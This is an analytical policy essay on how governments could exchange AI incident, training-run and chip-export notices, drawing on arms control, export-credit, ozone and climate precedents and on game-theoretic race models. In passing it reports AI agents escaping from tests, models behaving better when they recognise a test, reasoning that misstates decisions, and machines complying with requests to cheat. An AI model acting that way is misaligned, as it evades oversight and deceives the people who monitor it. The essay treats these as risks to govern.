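Some AI exports already fall under the OECD rules. If a participant's export credit agency lends money for a foreign data centre, the minimum rate applies as it would to a train. But an AI chip may be worth running for only about five years, and a loan must not outlast the goods it pays for. A loan for chips alone would rarely exceed the ten years that trigger advance notice, so competitors would hear of it only afterwards unless they asked. The rules also cover only the financing, not audits, checks on who rents the machines or the supplier's right to withdraw access.

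Governments could notify each other when they refuse an export licence, as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group do. Suppose a government refuses a licence for 20,000 advanced chips because the data centre operator will not identify its customers. It would send the other supplier governments the operator's name and owners, the approximate computing power requested and the reason for refusing. A government that received a similar application would consult the first government before deciding. They would have perhaps ten days to finish, so that the first government could not stall.

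The words "essentially identical" would need a broader meaning for chips than for machine tools. A refused buyer could order another chip model, split the order between subsidiaries or rent the computing power instead, so officials should compare the end user and the total computing power, and ignore the product name. Both the countries that design chips and those that host large data centres would have to take part.

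A second type of notice could cover safeguards. The suppliers would first agree on a short list of them, such as regular audits and checks on customers' identity. A government that planned to approve a large sale without one of these safeguards would notify the others ten days in advance and explain why. The OECD rules on tied aid offer a useful model for this explanation. A donor that goes ahead with an offer without substantial support from the others must write to the OECD's secretary-general and state the overriding non-trade national interest that forces it to do so.

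It would be dangerous to let countries match a competitor's weaker safeguards. When Japan matches South Korea's cheap loan for trains, taxpayers subsidise the buyer, but the trains are no less safe. If China matched an American offer of chips without audits, the American supplier would lose any sales advantage, but the customer could avoid audits whichever chips it bought. Governments could safely allow matching on loans and prices. For safeguards, they would do better to copy the OECD rule that suspends a disputed offer until the participants have met, which would give them time to restore the audit before a competitor drops it too.

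### Few suppliers, rivals and the danger of a cartel

Few countries can supply frontier chips and models, so if one refused to take part, it would matter more than China's absence from the OECD group. The United States can also control many foreign sales through its own export rules, so it needs other governments' cooperation less. Chinese officials may see a system of shared refusals as a way to extend American export controls to China's customers.

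Between rivals, a notice of refusal would also be a sales lead. If the United States told China that it had refused an application from a Malaysian operator, a Chinese chip company could approach the operator immediately. A neutral office could reduce this risk by holding the notices and disclosing a refusal only to a government that had already received an application from the same customer. The government would have to show that the application was real, because otherwise it could invent applications to search the register for potential customers. Even then, the two countries might disagree on whether the customer was dangerous or merely friendly with the other side.

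Competition law limits how far companies can take part. In the United States and the European Union, competitors may not agree on the terms they will offer, and exchanging commercially sensitive plans can also be illegal. Governments can exchange notices with less legal risk than companies, but a company that received a rival's prices through a ministry might still be at risk. The notices should therefore leave out prices and delivery dates, and officials should not pass the notices on to sales teams. Access to models is harder to handle through government notices because the developer usually decides whom to serve, often without a licence. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A narrow exchange about customers who had tried to misuse a model might get similar treatment, though a joint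 refusal to supply them would need separate legal advice.

Customers may reasonably fear a suppliers' cartel even if the law permits the arrangement. Two or three governments that agreed on minimum safeguards could use the same meetings to agree that every buyer must also invest in their economies or support them at the UN. Developing countries have long suspected nuclear suppliers of using security to protect their own industries, and Brazil's objection to the export credit rules was similar. The suppliers could partly address this concern by publishing the list of safeguards, keeping all other conditions out of the talks, and telling refused customers the reason and letting them reply. The OECD group similarly keeps messages about individual deals confidential but publishes its country risk ratings and the common lines its members have agreed.

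## Why states report when nobody can make them

Legal force alone does not explain which states report. Russia and the United States have kept telling each other about missile tests throughout the war in Ukraine. WTO members have a legal duty to report their subsidies, but more than half were still over a year late with their last reports.

The table compares the main regimes, with the US-China AI channel in the last row.

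| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Independent detection | Benefit to the reporter | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Release that could matter for safety abroad | "Forthwith" | IAEA and affected states | Sender may give details in confidence | Strong once fallout crosses a border | Mainly credibility | Japan prompt in 2011; nobody has admitted the 2017 ruthenium release |
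| Disease outbreaks | Listed disease, or two of four questions | 24 hours after assessment | WHO | Partial, ends if the disease spreads | Fairly strong: doctors, press, travellers | Help, sometimes vaccine | Mixed |
| US-Russia missile launches | Planned long-range test | At least 24 hours before | The other government | Yes | Strong: satellites | Avoids a mistaken counterattack | No reported disruption since 1988 |
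| New START declarations | Periodic data, changes to forces | Twice a year, plus notices | The other government | Mostly | Strong: satellites, inspections | The other side's data | Over 25,000 notices, then suspension in 2023 |
| Vienna Document | Exercise above a size threshold | 42 days before | OSCE members | Shared among members | Strong for large forces | Fewer false alarms | Often evaded; no Russian answer in 2022 |
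| Biological forms | Each calendar year | 15 April | All parties | Sender decides | Weak | Little | About half file |
| Civil plutonium | Stock at year's end | Yearly | IAEA | Published | Weak for domestic stocks | Little | No Chinese figure since 2016 |
| Subsidies | Programmes in force | Every two years | WTO members | Published | Partial | Little, and a risk of tariffs | 44 per cent filed for 2025 |
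| Draft product rules | Significant effect on trade | Before adoption | WTO members | Published | Strong: exporters meet the rule | Early warning of objections | Over 4,000 notices in 2024 |
| Export credits | Unusually long loans and certain exceptions | Usually 10 days before commitment | Other participants | Yes | Partial: competing exporters | Rivals' terms | Worked among members; their share of lending shrank |
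| Refused exports (Wassenaar) | Refusal of a sensitive sale | 30 to 60 days | Other members | Yes | Weak | Others learn of a risky buyer | Secret |
| US-China AI channel | Undefined | None | The other government | No published rule | Depends on the incident | Avoids misreading | None yet |

Deadlines explain little of this pattern. The biological forms have an exact due date, and about half the parties miss it. The nuclear convention sets no limit in hours, yet Japan reported Fukushima the same day. Confidentiality doesn't explain it either, since governments keep launch notices secret but publish draft product rules, and both systems work fairly well.

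The records fit better with the idea that states report what others would detect anyway and what they benefit from disclosing. Other governments would notice a missile launch or a new product rule, and the sender gains by telling them first. With biological research and stored plutonium, outsiders have few ways to learn the facts, and an honest sender gets little in return. Detection alone does not ensure disclosure, though. Everybody could see the Russian troops in 2022, but Russia still did not explain them under the Vienna Document.

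### A simple model of the choice

A small model can illustrate how detection and benefit work together, but nobody has measured its quantities for any of these regimes.

Suppose that reporting an event costs a government C, in embarrassment, lost trade or secrets given away, and brings a benefit B, such as technical help or fewer false alarms. If the government stays silent, others discover the event with probability q. It then bears the cost C anyway, because the facts are out, and also loses future cooperation worth K. Reporting leaves it with B − C, while silence costs it q(C + K) on average. It does better by reporting when

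C(1 − q) < B + qK

A government that stays silent gives up the benefit of reporting, B. It saves C if it is not discovered and loses cooperation worth K if it is. Reporting is therefore the better choice when the chance of discovery is greater than (C − B)/(C + K), because the expected saving from silence is then less than the benefit given up plus the expected loss of cooperation.

| Change | C | B | K | q must exceed |
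|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Larger benefit | 10 | 4 | 5 | 0.4 |
| More cooperation to lose | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.45 |
| Shorter future | 10 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| Shorter future, larger benefit | 10 | 4 | 1.25 | 0.53 |

In this example, adding 3 to the benefit does more to encourage reporting than adding 5 to the cooperation at stake. A government receives the benefit every time it reports, but loses the cooperation only if it is caught hiding something.

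When q is close to 1, a government gains almost nothing by staying silent, so even a small benefit is enough to make it report. This fits the Soviet Union's acknowledgment of the Chernobyl accident on the same evening that Sweden found the fallout. When q is only 0.1, as it might be for an accident inside a laboratory, threats have little effect. With C at 10 and B at 1, the government would report only if K, the value of the cooperation at stake, were above 80. If K were 5, B would have to be above 8.5.

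Confidentiality increases the benefit B in this model. A government that reports privately may avoid part of the embarrassment or lost trade it would suffer if a newspaper broke the story. If the avoided harm is worth 3, B rises from 1 to 4. A rule that protected the government equally whether it reported or got caught would not raise B.

### Why a race shortens the future

The value of future cooperation depends on how long a government expects to need it. If cooperation is worth v a year and the government gives each further year a weight of d relative to the one before, then

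K = vd/(1 − d)

If v is 1.25 and d is 0.8, future cooperation is worth four years' value, so K is 5. If d is instead 0.5, future cooperation is worth only one year's value, so K falls to 1.25 and the required chance of discovery rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

The weight d reflects both patience and the chance that the relationship will still matter next year. In a race for a decisive lead, each government may expect one of them to soon be so far ahead that it no longer needs the other's reports. The government that falls behind may then have no way to insist on receiving reports. Both governments therefore have less reason to protect an exchange that could be worthless in two years.

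*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries competing to build superintelligence. It represents the size of the prize as a "winner's advantage" between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything. The closer to 1 two governments think this advantage is, the lower d should be. A race can also raise C, because a rival can use the disclosed information immediately. If C rose to 15 while K stayed at 1.25 and B at 1, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 0.86.

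As an agreement's fixed end date approaches, governments also have less to lose by ending exchanges. The 2021 extension of New START ran for five years, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. Russia had other reasons for suspending its participation in 2023, but by then at most three years of exchanges remained under the treaty.

Vaynman, however, argues in a 2026 book on arms control that uncertainty caused by leadership changes and unrest can make rivals more willing to sign an agreement. States that had relied on informal understandings hedge by adding a lightly monitored agreement. Those that expect deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. A government might therefore start exchanging information about AI because it is unsure who will be in power next year, although the model suggests that the same uncertainty would make the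 exchange harder to sustain.

A new exchange also lacks a track record. Kaplow (2022), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions*, argues that each member of a security regime is willing to comply only as long as others do, and often cannot be sure that they are. An institution's track record reduces this doubt. The United States and Russia have exchanged launch notices for decades, but the United States and China will have no comparable record when one first sends the other an AI incident message. Each may therefore place little value on future cooperation at first.

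### Reports that expose more than the event

In the model, C is a single number, but much of it may come from information the recipient did not need. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) analyzes this problem mathematically. In the paper, one state can build weapons secretly, and its rival can respond with an arms race or war, or offer a deal. The first state can stay closed, so that the rival has to rely on its own intelligence, or it can open up through inspections, overflights or voluntary reports.

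A deal must let the rival see enough to be confident of catching any cheating, but not so much that it would rather attack or arm than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman prove that if openness did not affect military strength, some acceptable deal would always exist, however strong the temptation to cheat. When openness exposes weaknesses, there may be no level of openness that satisfies both sides.

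Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections were therefore never thorough enough to reassure other governments. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces for fear of revealing military weaknesses. The most successful arms limits of that period covered large warships, which the great powers could monitor through espionage.

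A government with nothing to hide about an event might still refuse to report it, because monitoring might expose other secrets along with its target. Coe and Vaynman call such secrets "colocated", and a model's logs contain many of them. By their reasoning, a count of chips at a privately owned commercial data centre should be easier to obtain than the logs, because fewer secrets are colocated with it.

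Their theory is about limits on weapons, and a government that discloses without accepting limits can usually reveal less. But they note that voluntary reports may also let a rival infer things the sender meant to keep secret. A Carnegie Endowment (2012) article on nuclear weapons complains that advocates of transparency seldom ask whether it could weaken deterrence. An AI agreement needs to be equally specific about what information the sender will share and what it will withhold.

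### Detection that nobody can use

Independent detection puts pressure on a silent government only if the state that detects the event is willing to reveal it. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to expose others' violations but hold back because releasing the evidence would reveal how they got it. If a state published an intercepted message, for example, the other side could work out which of its phones was tapped. An international body can help if it can analyse and act on such evidence without circulating it widely.

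Carnegie and Carson examined data on intelligence disclosures and known cases of nuclear proliferation. According to a summary of their findings, once the IAEA became better able to protect intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. A drawback is that states that supply intelligence gain subtle leverage. A country with a large spy service could report its rivals' failures but not its allies'.

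Suppose American intelligence has a 70 per cent chance of learning about a concealed Chinese incident, but can reveal what it knows only half the time. China then faces a 35 per cent chance of being confronted, below the 60 per cent needed to make reporting worthwhile in the starting case. If a trusted body let the United States use its evidence nine times out of ten, the chance of confrontation would rise to 63 per cent, and China would do slightly better by reporting.

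A neutral body that held states' evidence would become a target for spies. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for both intelligence agencies and verification organisations, but considers it critical to verifying arms control agreements. An AI channel between two countries has no neutral body to protect either side's evidence. The two governments could partly make up for this by promising to answer each other's questions even when the sender does not disclose its source, though some questions would be based on rumours.

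Publicizing every failure to report could also do harm. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson) argues that publicity often weakens international rules, because it reveals how common violations are and can make violators seem more threatening to other states. If governments will report only while others do, a published list of missing reports might persuade some that still report to stop. This effect is weaker where nearly every state reports, because one missing report does not suggest that the whole system is failing.

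### Do states keep promises, or make easy ones?

Ministries may not calculate costs and probabilities before every report. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their agreements. They do not claim that this can be proved, and they think the opposite view, that states comply only when it suits them, is also an assumption. They propose judging the two assumptions by which is more useful for improving compliance.

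States may comply with treaties that nobody can enforce for three reasons. First, weighing a treaty's advantages and disadvantages each time takes a lot of work, so officials follow the established rule. The staff who exchange launch notices every few weeks, for example, probably do not ask each time whether withholding one would benefit their state. Second, states negotiate treaties to fit their interests, and sometimes discover new interests while negotiating. Third, officials feel obliged to obey the law.

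Chayes and Chayes attribute most failures to comply with treaties to unclear wording, limited capacity and the time that social and economic change takes. Governments can also exploit unclear wording. The 1972 treaty on missile defences required certain radars to be on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react. Some analysts thought this encouraged the Soviet Union to build the next radar, at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the border. A vague rule about which AI incidents to report could invite similar testing, with each unreported incident a little more serious than the last.

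Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, object that a high rate of compliance may only mean that states avoid difficult promises and sign treaties that ask for little they would not have done anyway. They compare this to a school orchestra that has stopped rehearsing but still plays few wrong notes because it has switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn.

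Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as the amount of change it demands. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each can punish cheating by abandoning the agreement. A threat to abandon it for two periods is enough to support a tariff cut of 5 per cent. Even a threat to abandon it forever cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal as cuts get deeper.

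Their history supports the same conclusion. The first US-Soviet limits on offensive nuclear weapons, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing number. The second agreement still allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Where cooperation deepened, as in the WTO and the European Union, governments also strengthened enforcement.

Downs and colleagues' most telling example about disclosure is the naval treaty of the 1920s. Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent, and two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons, although the limit was 33,000. Downs and colleagues think unclear wording cannot explain all of this. They also cite a historian who found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Espionage may therefore have worked less well for cruisers than Coe and Vaynman's account of large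 warships suggests.

The disclosure regimes give each side some support. Launch notices require little and have lasted, which fits the argument of Downs and colleagues. The far deeper exchange under New START collapsed when relations broke down. But the biological forms also require little, and half the parties do not send them. Chayes and Chayes explain this better, since many of these states have small ministries, no weapons programme and nobody waiting for the form. Making reports easy isn't enough when sending one brings almost no benefit and failing to send one has no consequences.

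Chayes and Chayes also think the parties to a treaty should accept imperfect compliance if the overall level is acceptable given the treaty's purpose. That is reasonable for subsidy reports, because one missing list harms few people. It is less suitable for AI incidents, because a government could report a hundred minor intrusions and conceal the only serious one.

### When knowledge of a rival makes a race more dangerous

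Disclosing information about who is ahead in a race could make everyone less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this danger.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity between teams is measured from 0 to 1. At 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

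The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. A higher μ means skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, disaster is always least likely when no team knows any team's capability, even its own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability and the weak ones take risks, so a disaster is likely only if both are weak. With full information, the leader cuts corners whenever the other team is close behind. Full information is therefore more dangerous than private information when both teams are strong and hostile. But in the last row, where there is less enmity and skill matters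 less, full information is safer.

Openness looks particularly dangerous under the assumption that the team with the higher score is certain to win, because even a tiny lead is then worth a large risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption by adding luck. In their model of two states, a number called decisiveness sets how much a lead in performance improves the chance of winning. When decisiveness is zero, the result is a coin toss. As it grows, the better-performing state's chance of winning approaches certainty.

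When states learn about each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically reduce safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except when decisiveness is high, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly raises a state's chance of winning. In their main numerical example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous when decisiveness rises above 6. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 per cent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 6, and 88 per cent at 20.

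In another version of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. This seems closer to AI, since agents have escaped from tests at more than one company. Each state then bears only part of the consequences of its own caution, so both invest less in safety. If winner and loser affect the risk equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability, the level of safety falls by up to 45 per cent.

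During the missile race of the 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without proving that they had them. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Public knowledge of the true gap might have slowed the race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly proved Soviet progress in a close contest, and the United States responded by speeding up its satellite programme.

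These examples fit the model, but each illustrates a different combination of secrecy and distance between rivals, so none can be checked against a similar case. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite work by Stafford and others in which a larger gap between rivals makes a race riskier when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a lagging state avoids a risky technology until it catches up if it is not very capable or the two sides are only moderately hostile. Nobody has measured how decisive a lead in frontier AI would be, so the models cannot show whether openness about capabilities would currently help.

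Both models also treat information only as knowledge of who is more capable, which leaves out much of what states might disclose. An incident report can show that the technology is more dangerous than developers thought, which would give the recipient a reason to be more careful even in a close race. States might also report that a developer has paused a training run. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of competing firms, finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot reliably see whether others have stopped, each waits for the others to give up first. Reliable news of a pause could therefore reduce danger even where a comparison of capabilities would increase it.

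### Features for incidents, training runs and access terms

A duty to report at once suits AI incidents that leave traces abroad, because the developer's government has something to lose by waiting. Unauthorised access by an agent should trigger the report, which should go to a permanent office and omit details of the model's abilities.

For an accident that stays inside a laboratory, the chance of discovery may be close to the 0.1 in the earlier example, so a duty to report backed only by the threat of losing cooperation would probably fail. Governments would need to offer something valuable for each report, such as detection tools, technical help or similar reports from other countries' laboratories. They should also keep the developer's name confidential where they can. Even then, the reward might be too small, particularly if the accident revealed an ability that no rival yet had.

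Large training runs are easier to detect, but telling a rival about them also puts a state at a greater disadvantage. Reporting only a broad range for the computation used would reduce that disadvantage and make close comparisons harder, which matters if a lead would be highly decisive. A right to ask questions about large sites would add some pressure to report. Governments have less reason to exchange detailed capability results, because these are the most likely to set off a dangerous race between close rivals.

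Access terms are most like export credits. Customers and competing suppliers already know part of each deal, and a supplier that shares its own terms can learn what others are offering. Suppliers also make many deals over the years, so they have a reason to protect future cooperation. A confidential notice before signing would suit them better than an annual public report, which would arrive after the customer had chosen. The benefit depends on the main competitors taking part.

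### How far the evidence reaches

These recommendations warrant only moderate confidence. They rest on just eleven older arrangements, each of which states chose to create or join. States may have agreed to launch notices because they already wanted to send them, in which case copying the format would not get them to report on a subject they would rather keep secret. The useful features also tend to appear together. Launch notices combine satellites, a permanent office, equal duties and the fear of nuclear war, so nobody can tell how well the office would work without that fear.

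The records also differ in reliability. Anyone can count missing subsidy reports, but hidden accidents never enter the statistics, and refused exports stay secret. In the model, the government already knows about the event, but for frontier AI that depends on the company. The model also treats reporting as a yes-or-no choice, although many failures were delays. India took about two days to acknowledge its stray missile, even though Pakistan was certain to notice.

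Comparisons within the same group of governments are more convincing, because differences between countries cannot explain them. Russia and the United States continued launch notices after they stopped exchanging most data on their forces. WTO members send thousands of draft rules but neglect their subsidy reports. African countries reported less meningitis after pilgrims faced new restrictions, and more after reporting began to bring vaccine. All three comparisons support the idea that governments report more when they benefit from it and less when it harms them, but none shows how large a reward an AI developer's government would need in order to report.

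## What can follow a missed or false disclosure

Governments will sometimes fail in their duty to report, even when reporting is well rewarded. The other side then has to work out whether the silent government did not know about the event, lacked the staff to report it or is hiding it. A remedy that suits one of these cases can do harm in another, so it makes sense to begin with steps that do little damage if the suspicion is wrong.

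| Remedy, mildest first | What it requires | What it may cost the state that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Query, then consultation | A contact point and some clue | The other side learns what it has noticed |
| Help with reporting | A government that wants to report | Money and staff |
| Inquiry by a neutral body | Consent from whoever holds the evidence | It may have to accept unwelcome findings |
| Publication of the gap | A clear due date or usable evidence | Exposed sources, a more defensive partner |
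| Suspension of reciprocal exchange | Information the other side wants | It stops receiving information too |
| Withdrawal of safety findings, models or chips | A customer that depends on them | Lost sales, less safe systems abroad |
| Exit | Notice, if the text requires it | It can no longer hold the other side to the promise |

A query lets an honest government correct a mistake in private. It works best with a deadline for the answer and a right to call a meeting if the answer is poor. Ukraine used such a right in February 2022. If officials reply that they could not collect the information, the other side can offer a template, software for searching logs or training for a duty office, but this won't help if the government has the information and is hiding it.

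A neutral inquiry suits cases where the two sides disagree about what happened. In October 1904 a Russian fleet fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Britain and Russia came close to war, but agreed to let five admirals from different countries establish the facts. The admirals found that no torpedo boats had been there, and Russia paid about £65,000 in compensation. An inquiry into a disputed AI disclosure would also need the suspected state's consent, because the developer's logs are on its territory.

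Publication puts on record that a report is missing, and a government with its own evidence can add what the other government left out, as the United States did with Chinese subsidies. Publication is a poor first step, though, because officials who might have admitted an oversight privately may defend it once it is public.

Suspension means withholding one's own reports until the other side resumes reporting. In 2023 the United States withheld New START data from Russia, calling this a lawful countermeasure that it would reverse if Russia complied. The measure did not bring Russia back into compliance, but both countries kept exchanging the missile launch notices that protect them.

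The choice of what to suspend would matter even more for AI, because a state that stops sending incident warnings also harms itself. If one of its AI agents escaped, the other side could mistake the escape for an attack. A government that wants to apply pressure should instead withhold information such as research summaries or details of planned training runs. Governments do not always keep crisis communication open. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

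Withholding safety findings is also a bad response, since the other country's agents may break into the withholding state's networks next. Withdrawing models or chips would hurt a dependent customer such as the UAE, but it would also hurt hospitals and companies that had nothing to do with the missing report. A competing supplier could remove the pressure by matching the lost offer. China already faces American controls on advanced chips, so Washington has less left to withdraw.

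### What the law allows

A government can respond to a missing report with retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation, such as recalling an ambassador, cancelling a visit or ending voluntary aid. Retorsion needs no legal justification, so it is available whether the report was due under a treaty or only under a political promise.

Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) allows states to suspend a treaty after a "material breach", which means either repudiating the treaty without justification or violating a provision essential to its purpose. One late report would probably not qualify, but concealing a major incident probably would if the treaty's purpose was to make states report incidents.

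Under a treaty between two states, the injured state may then suspend or terminate all or part of it. Under a treaty with many parties, the other parties can suspend or end it, for everyone or for the defaulting state, only by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state without the others' agreement. That party normally has to give written reasons and allow at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency.

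A countermeasure lets an injured state temporarily break one of its own obligations towards the state that wronged it. The United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) allow this only to induce the other state to comply, and require the measure to be commensurate with the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state must usually first call on the other to comply and offer to negotiate, and it may not use force.

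Two cases illustrate what counts as proportionate. In 1978 France stopped an American airline from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States prepared to bar Air France's flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators found the American response acceptable. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Czechoslovakia had responded disproportionately by diverting most of the Danube after Hungary abandoned its share of a joint dam project.

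A state cannot respond to a broken political promise with suspension under Article 60, which requires a treaty, or with a countermeasure, which requires a wrongful act. If China failed to send an alert through the new AI channel, the United States could not use that failure to justify breaking a trade commitment. But it could immediately stop sending its own alerts, because it never had a legal duty to send them.

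### Ozone: money, a committee and measurements from the air

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combines most of the milder remedies. Governments report how much of these chemicals they produce, import and export each year. If figures are missing or suggest a violation, the secretariat asks the government for an explanation. If it receives none within about three months, it can take the case to a committee of ten parties. Other parties can also raise a case, as can a government that expects to miss its own target.

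The committee usually begins with a plan and an offer of help. If that fails, the parties can issue a caution or suspend a state's rights under the protocol, including rights to trade and funding. A separate fund has given developing countries more than $4 billion, and a country that does not report its starting figures can lose its eligibility for that money. In recent years nearly all of the 198 parties have reported.

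Russia said in 1995 that it could not stop producing ozone-depleting chemicals by the Montreal Protocol's deadline. The treaty's parties restricted its exports of the chemicals and made foreign help depend on its progress. Russia closed its production by the end of 2000, several years late.

Reports that look accurate can still be false. According to official figures, production of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, had almost ended by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, and his colleagues reported that annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, after 2012. Slow leaks from old foam could hardly explain such a sudden rise.

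A team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol then used measurements from stations on Jeju, South Korea, and Hateruma, Japan. By comparing peaks in CFC-11 with wind patterns, they traced an increase in emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. There were too few stations to locate the rest. Campaigners had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11. The Chinese government inspected factories and acted against illegal producers.

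By 2019 eastern China's emissions had fallen to around 5,000 tonnes a year, about 10,000 below their 2014–2017 level. Global emissions fell from roughly 70,000 tonnes in 2018 to about 52,000 in 2019. The fall came soon after publication, which suggests that exposure worked, although emissions of related chemicals indicate that some production had already begun to decline in 2017.

The official reports omitted this production, so the committee could not have found it there. Scientists who were monitoring the air for their own reasons made the measurements, and even they needed about five years to notice and publish the rise. For AI, money and a patient committee could improve reporting by governments that are willing but disorganised, but detecting deliberate concealment would still require an equivalent of the measuring stations.

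### Paris: reminders without penalties

Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each government sets its own emissions target and must submit a new one every five years. A committee of 12 experts follows up on missing targets and reports. Its rules require it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", so it can talk to the government, suggest help or a plan, and record that a report is missing.

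Only 13 parties submitted new climate targets by the February 2025 deadline. By September, 57 of 194 had done so, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). The count passed 110 during the UN climate conference that November. Many governments apparently wanted a target to announce there, so the conference may have prompted more submissions than the committee's reminders did. The next regular reports on emissions and progress are due on 31 December 2026.

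The contrast with the Montreal Protocol exaggerates the effect of penalties, because ozone reports are also easier to produce than climate targets. An ozone report contains trade and production figures for a few chemicals, whereas a climate target requires a political decision and can affect every power station and farm in a country. AI incident reports are closer to ozone reports in workload but closer to climate targets in political sensitivity. An incident report that is never filed would also be harder to spot than a missing climate target, because nobody knows in advance that a report is due.

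### Exit, and how much reputation is worth

A treaty's exit clause sets how long other states can rely on it after one party loses interest. If the treaty has no such clause, then by default states may not leave, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave.

| Agreement | Notice to leave | Must it give a reason? | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | No | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
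| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | Yes, "extraordinary events" | North Korea in 2003, though many states dispute it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | Yes | United States in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Yes | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year | No | United States, twice |

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from an agreement that caps the computation used in training. He considers a case in which a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to catch up and the members need time to stay ahead. The fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build, so the notice period would not need to be shorter. Most of the 86 treaties he cites had longer notice periods, and four months falls at the 28th percentile. If no outsider could realistically catch up, he would leave out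 the exit clause.

In a disclosure agreement, four months' notice would be useful for a different reason. The agreement does not restrict training, so a government has no need to leave it quickly, but the other parties need time to replace that government's reports with their own intelligence. The notice period would also cover the whole of the 90-day training run worked through earlier, so a government that started such a run the day after giving notice would still have to report it.

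Finke assumes that no state can switch off another's AI development, so he sees the damage a violation would do to a state's reputation as the main reason for great powers to comply. He adds that reputation matters more if states with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trade, which he considers uncertain. But reputation suffers only if others learn of the violation, and even then the harm may be small. After the ruthenium release of 2017, Russia's Rosatom kept building nuclear power plants in Turkey and Bangladesh. Its customers apparently cared more about price, finance and the reactors themselves than about the unexplained release.

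Reputation probably matters more when the same officials exchange messages often. If a government conceals one incident, others may not believe its next denial, even if the denial is true and comes during a crisis.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a technical way to prevent treaty breaches. States would deploy AI agents that carry out instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for treaty provisions that might apply, compare plausible interpretations and estimate the risk of a breach. It would refuse if the risk exceeded an agreed level.

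A ministry could compile its declaration of AI chips with agents that would refuse an official's instruction to leave out a data centre. Ordinary agents may make such fraud easier. The article cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did, and it notes that machines are less likely than people to leak to the press. The lower chance of a leak matters most for accidents confined to the laboratory.

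The proposal is better suited to false reports than to missing ones. Refusing forbidden actions does not make an agent send a report that nobody asked it to write, though a treaty could also instruct agents to act. The article also focuses on agents that states deploy, while the known break-ins came from companies' own tests.

The article acknowledges that an agent's written reasoning may not match how it reached its decision, and that some models behave better when they recognise a test. Each government would also have to prove that its agents run, and keep running, with the agreed text. A state that could hide a training project could probably also run agents without that text, so the other side would again depend on verification.

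### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

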